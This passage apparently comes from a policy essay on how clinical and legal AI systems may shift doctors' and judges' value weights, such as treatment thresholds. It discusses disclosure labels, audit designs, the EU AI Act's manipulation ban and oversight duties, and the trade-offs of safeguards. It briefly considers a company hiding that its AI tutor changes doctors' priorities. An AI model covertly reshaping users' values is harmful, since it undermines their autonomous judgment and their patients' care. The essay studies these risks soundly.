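Hospitals and courts do not have to rely on developers' rules. Basu reports that a symposium on responsible AI in health care proposed labels, similar to those on food, that would tell doctors which values a system applies by default. These "Values In the Model" labels would cover how a system distributes resources and how it treats individual patients, including how much risk it accepts and how it weighs quality of life. The symposium concluded that no existing organisation had all the expertise needed to look after the labels.

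Basu's pilot study shows one difficulty in writing such labels. GPT-5.2 rated the aggressiveness of its default recommendation 4 out of 5 in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated its own 2 in both. A label with GPT-5.2's average of 3.5 would describe neither recommendation. With only one case in each field, the study can't show whether the model is generally more aggressive in cardiology, but it suggests that a label would need separate entries for different medical fields.

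Basu also tested a form of disclosure by telling GPT-5.2 to state its default values before and after it read a patient's preferences. Its recommendations then moved in the expected direction for five of eight preferences instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. No published trial seems to have addressed whether labels would change what doctors do or what they learn.

Testing doctors would show more directly than a label on the software whether they had taken on an AI's values. Before adopting an AI, a hospital could give its doctors written cases that state the probabilities and likely results of treatment, and work out each doctor's threshold for treating. It would repeat the test a year later with the AI switched off. Existing audits of clinical AI examine the model's values rather than the doctors'.

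Thresholds can change for other reasons, such as a new guideline or a lawsuit, so the hospital would also need a group that worked without the AI. It could then compare the changes in the two groups, as Ash and colleagues did with judges.

If the AI improved diagnosis, the unassisted group's patients would miss the benefit. The group's members might also pick up the AI's habits from colleagues who used it, which would make the effect look smaller. A hospital could reduce the first problem by introducing the AI to departments in a random order, using each as a comparison until its turn came. But once every department had the AI, the hospital could no longer measure long-term effects this way, so it might need to keep a few departments or a partner hospital unassisted for longer.

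Checking ordinary records would be cheaper, since the hospital already has them, but they would not show whether doctors' beliefs or their weights had changed. On test cases, doctors who know that managers are checking their thresholds may give the answer in the hospital's protocol. Using both would at least show when a doctor's answers and practice differed.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation and automation bias separately. Article 5 bans some forms of manipulation. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies whether this is the system's objective or only its effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU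 AI Act* adds that the harm must be significant, and describes the aim as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions.

Most of the value drift discussed here would probably fall outside this ban. A tutor that labels patients by a 5% threshold uses no obviously manipulative technique, and significant harm would be hard to prove if many good doctors use the same threshold. The ban would be more likely to apply if a company knew that its tutor was changing doctors' priorities and hid it.

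Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to supply these systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on them too much, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 as part of a package to simplify the rules. According to its preamble, delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

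| Provision | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Oversight of high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include some in education and the courts (Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I (Article 14) | From August 2028 |

The first date comes from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The others come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Before the amendment, the oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The amendment also weakened the duty of organisations that supply or use AI to train their staff. They previously had to ensure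 that staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In the trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, wrong advice worsened the reasoning even of doctors who had taken a course on AI, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped. For one use of AI, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A second opinion doesn't depend on people noticing their own bias, but it would protect less against an AI's value weights if both people had trained with the same system.

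Article 14 also requires oversight only while a system is in use. If a court stopped using an AI bail system but its judges kept applying the system's priorities, the article would not require anyone to check for this.

### Whether safeguards do more harm than good

Safeguards that make it harder for an AI to change people's values could also block improvements. In the 1950s, a strict limit on preference changes might have stopped an AI from persuading doctors to tell patients that they had cancer. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention works badly when their existing preferences reflect problems such as discrimination or addiction. Someone then has to decide which changes count as improvements, and the limit provides no way to do that.

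One reply is that most of these safeguards do not prevent change. A doctor who learns that her tutor uses a 5% threshold can still adopt it, and an audit that finds a shift can lead to a discussion instead of an order to return to the old threshold. Doing nothing can also entrench values, because an AI trained on past decisions will keep teaching the priorities behind them. This reply is less convincing if managers treat every shift as a fault. They would be less likely to do so if they decided beforehand who would review the results and what could justify a change.

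Safeguards may also lead people to reject good advice. The carbohydrate experiment gives a rough estimate of this effect. Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient about equally often with the think-first designs (57%) as with an immediate explanation (56%). Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that when it was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the think-first designs and 72% with the explanation. This loss roughly cancelled the gain from the think-first designs when the AI was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the think-first designs would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

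This is a good argument against slowing people down before every piece of factual advice from a reliable system. It is weaker for value weights, because there is no correct ratio of missed diagnoses to unnecessary treatments. A hospital could let doctors accept the AI's risk estimate with little delay and ask for their own judgment only about the weights. Facts and values are hard to separate in some advice, but fairly easy to separate in a treatment threshold.

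Protecting a doctor's existing weights is not always good for patients, either. In the study by Ebell and colleagues, American and Swiss doctors began testing for influenza at very different levels of risk, and a patient has no particular reason to prefer the level used in the country where she falls ill. When there is time to ask, her own view of the harms and benefits should count for more in deciding her treatment than the AI's default or the doctor's. A tutor could teach doctors to ask patients for their views and use them to work out the threshold.
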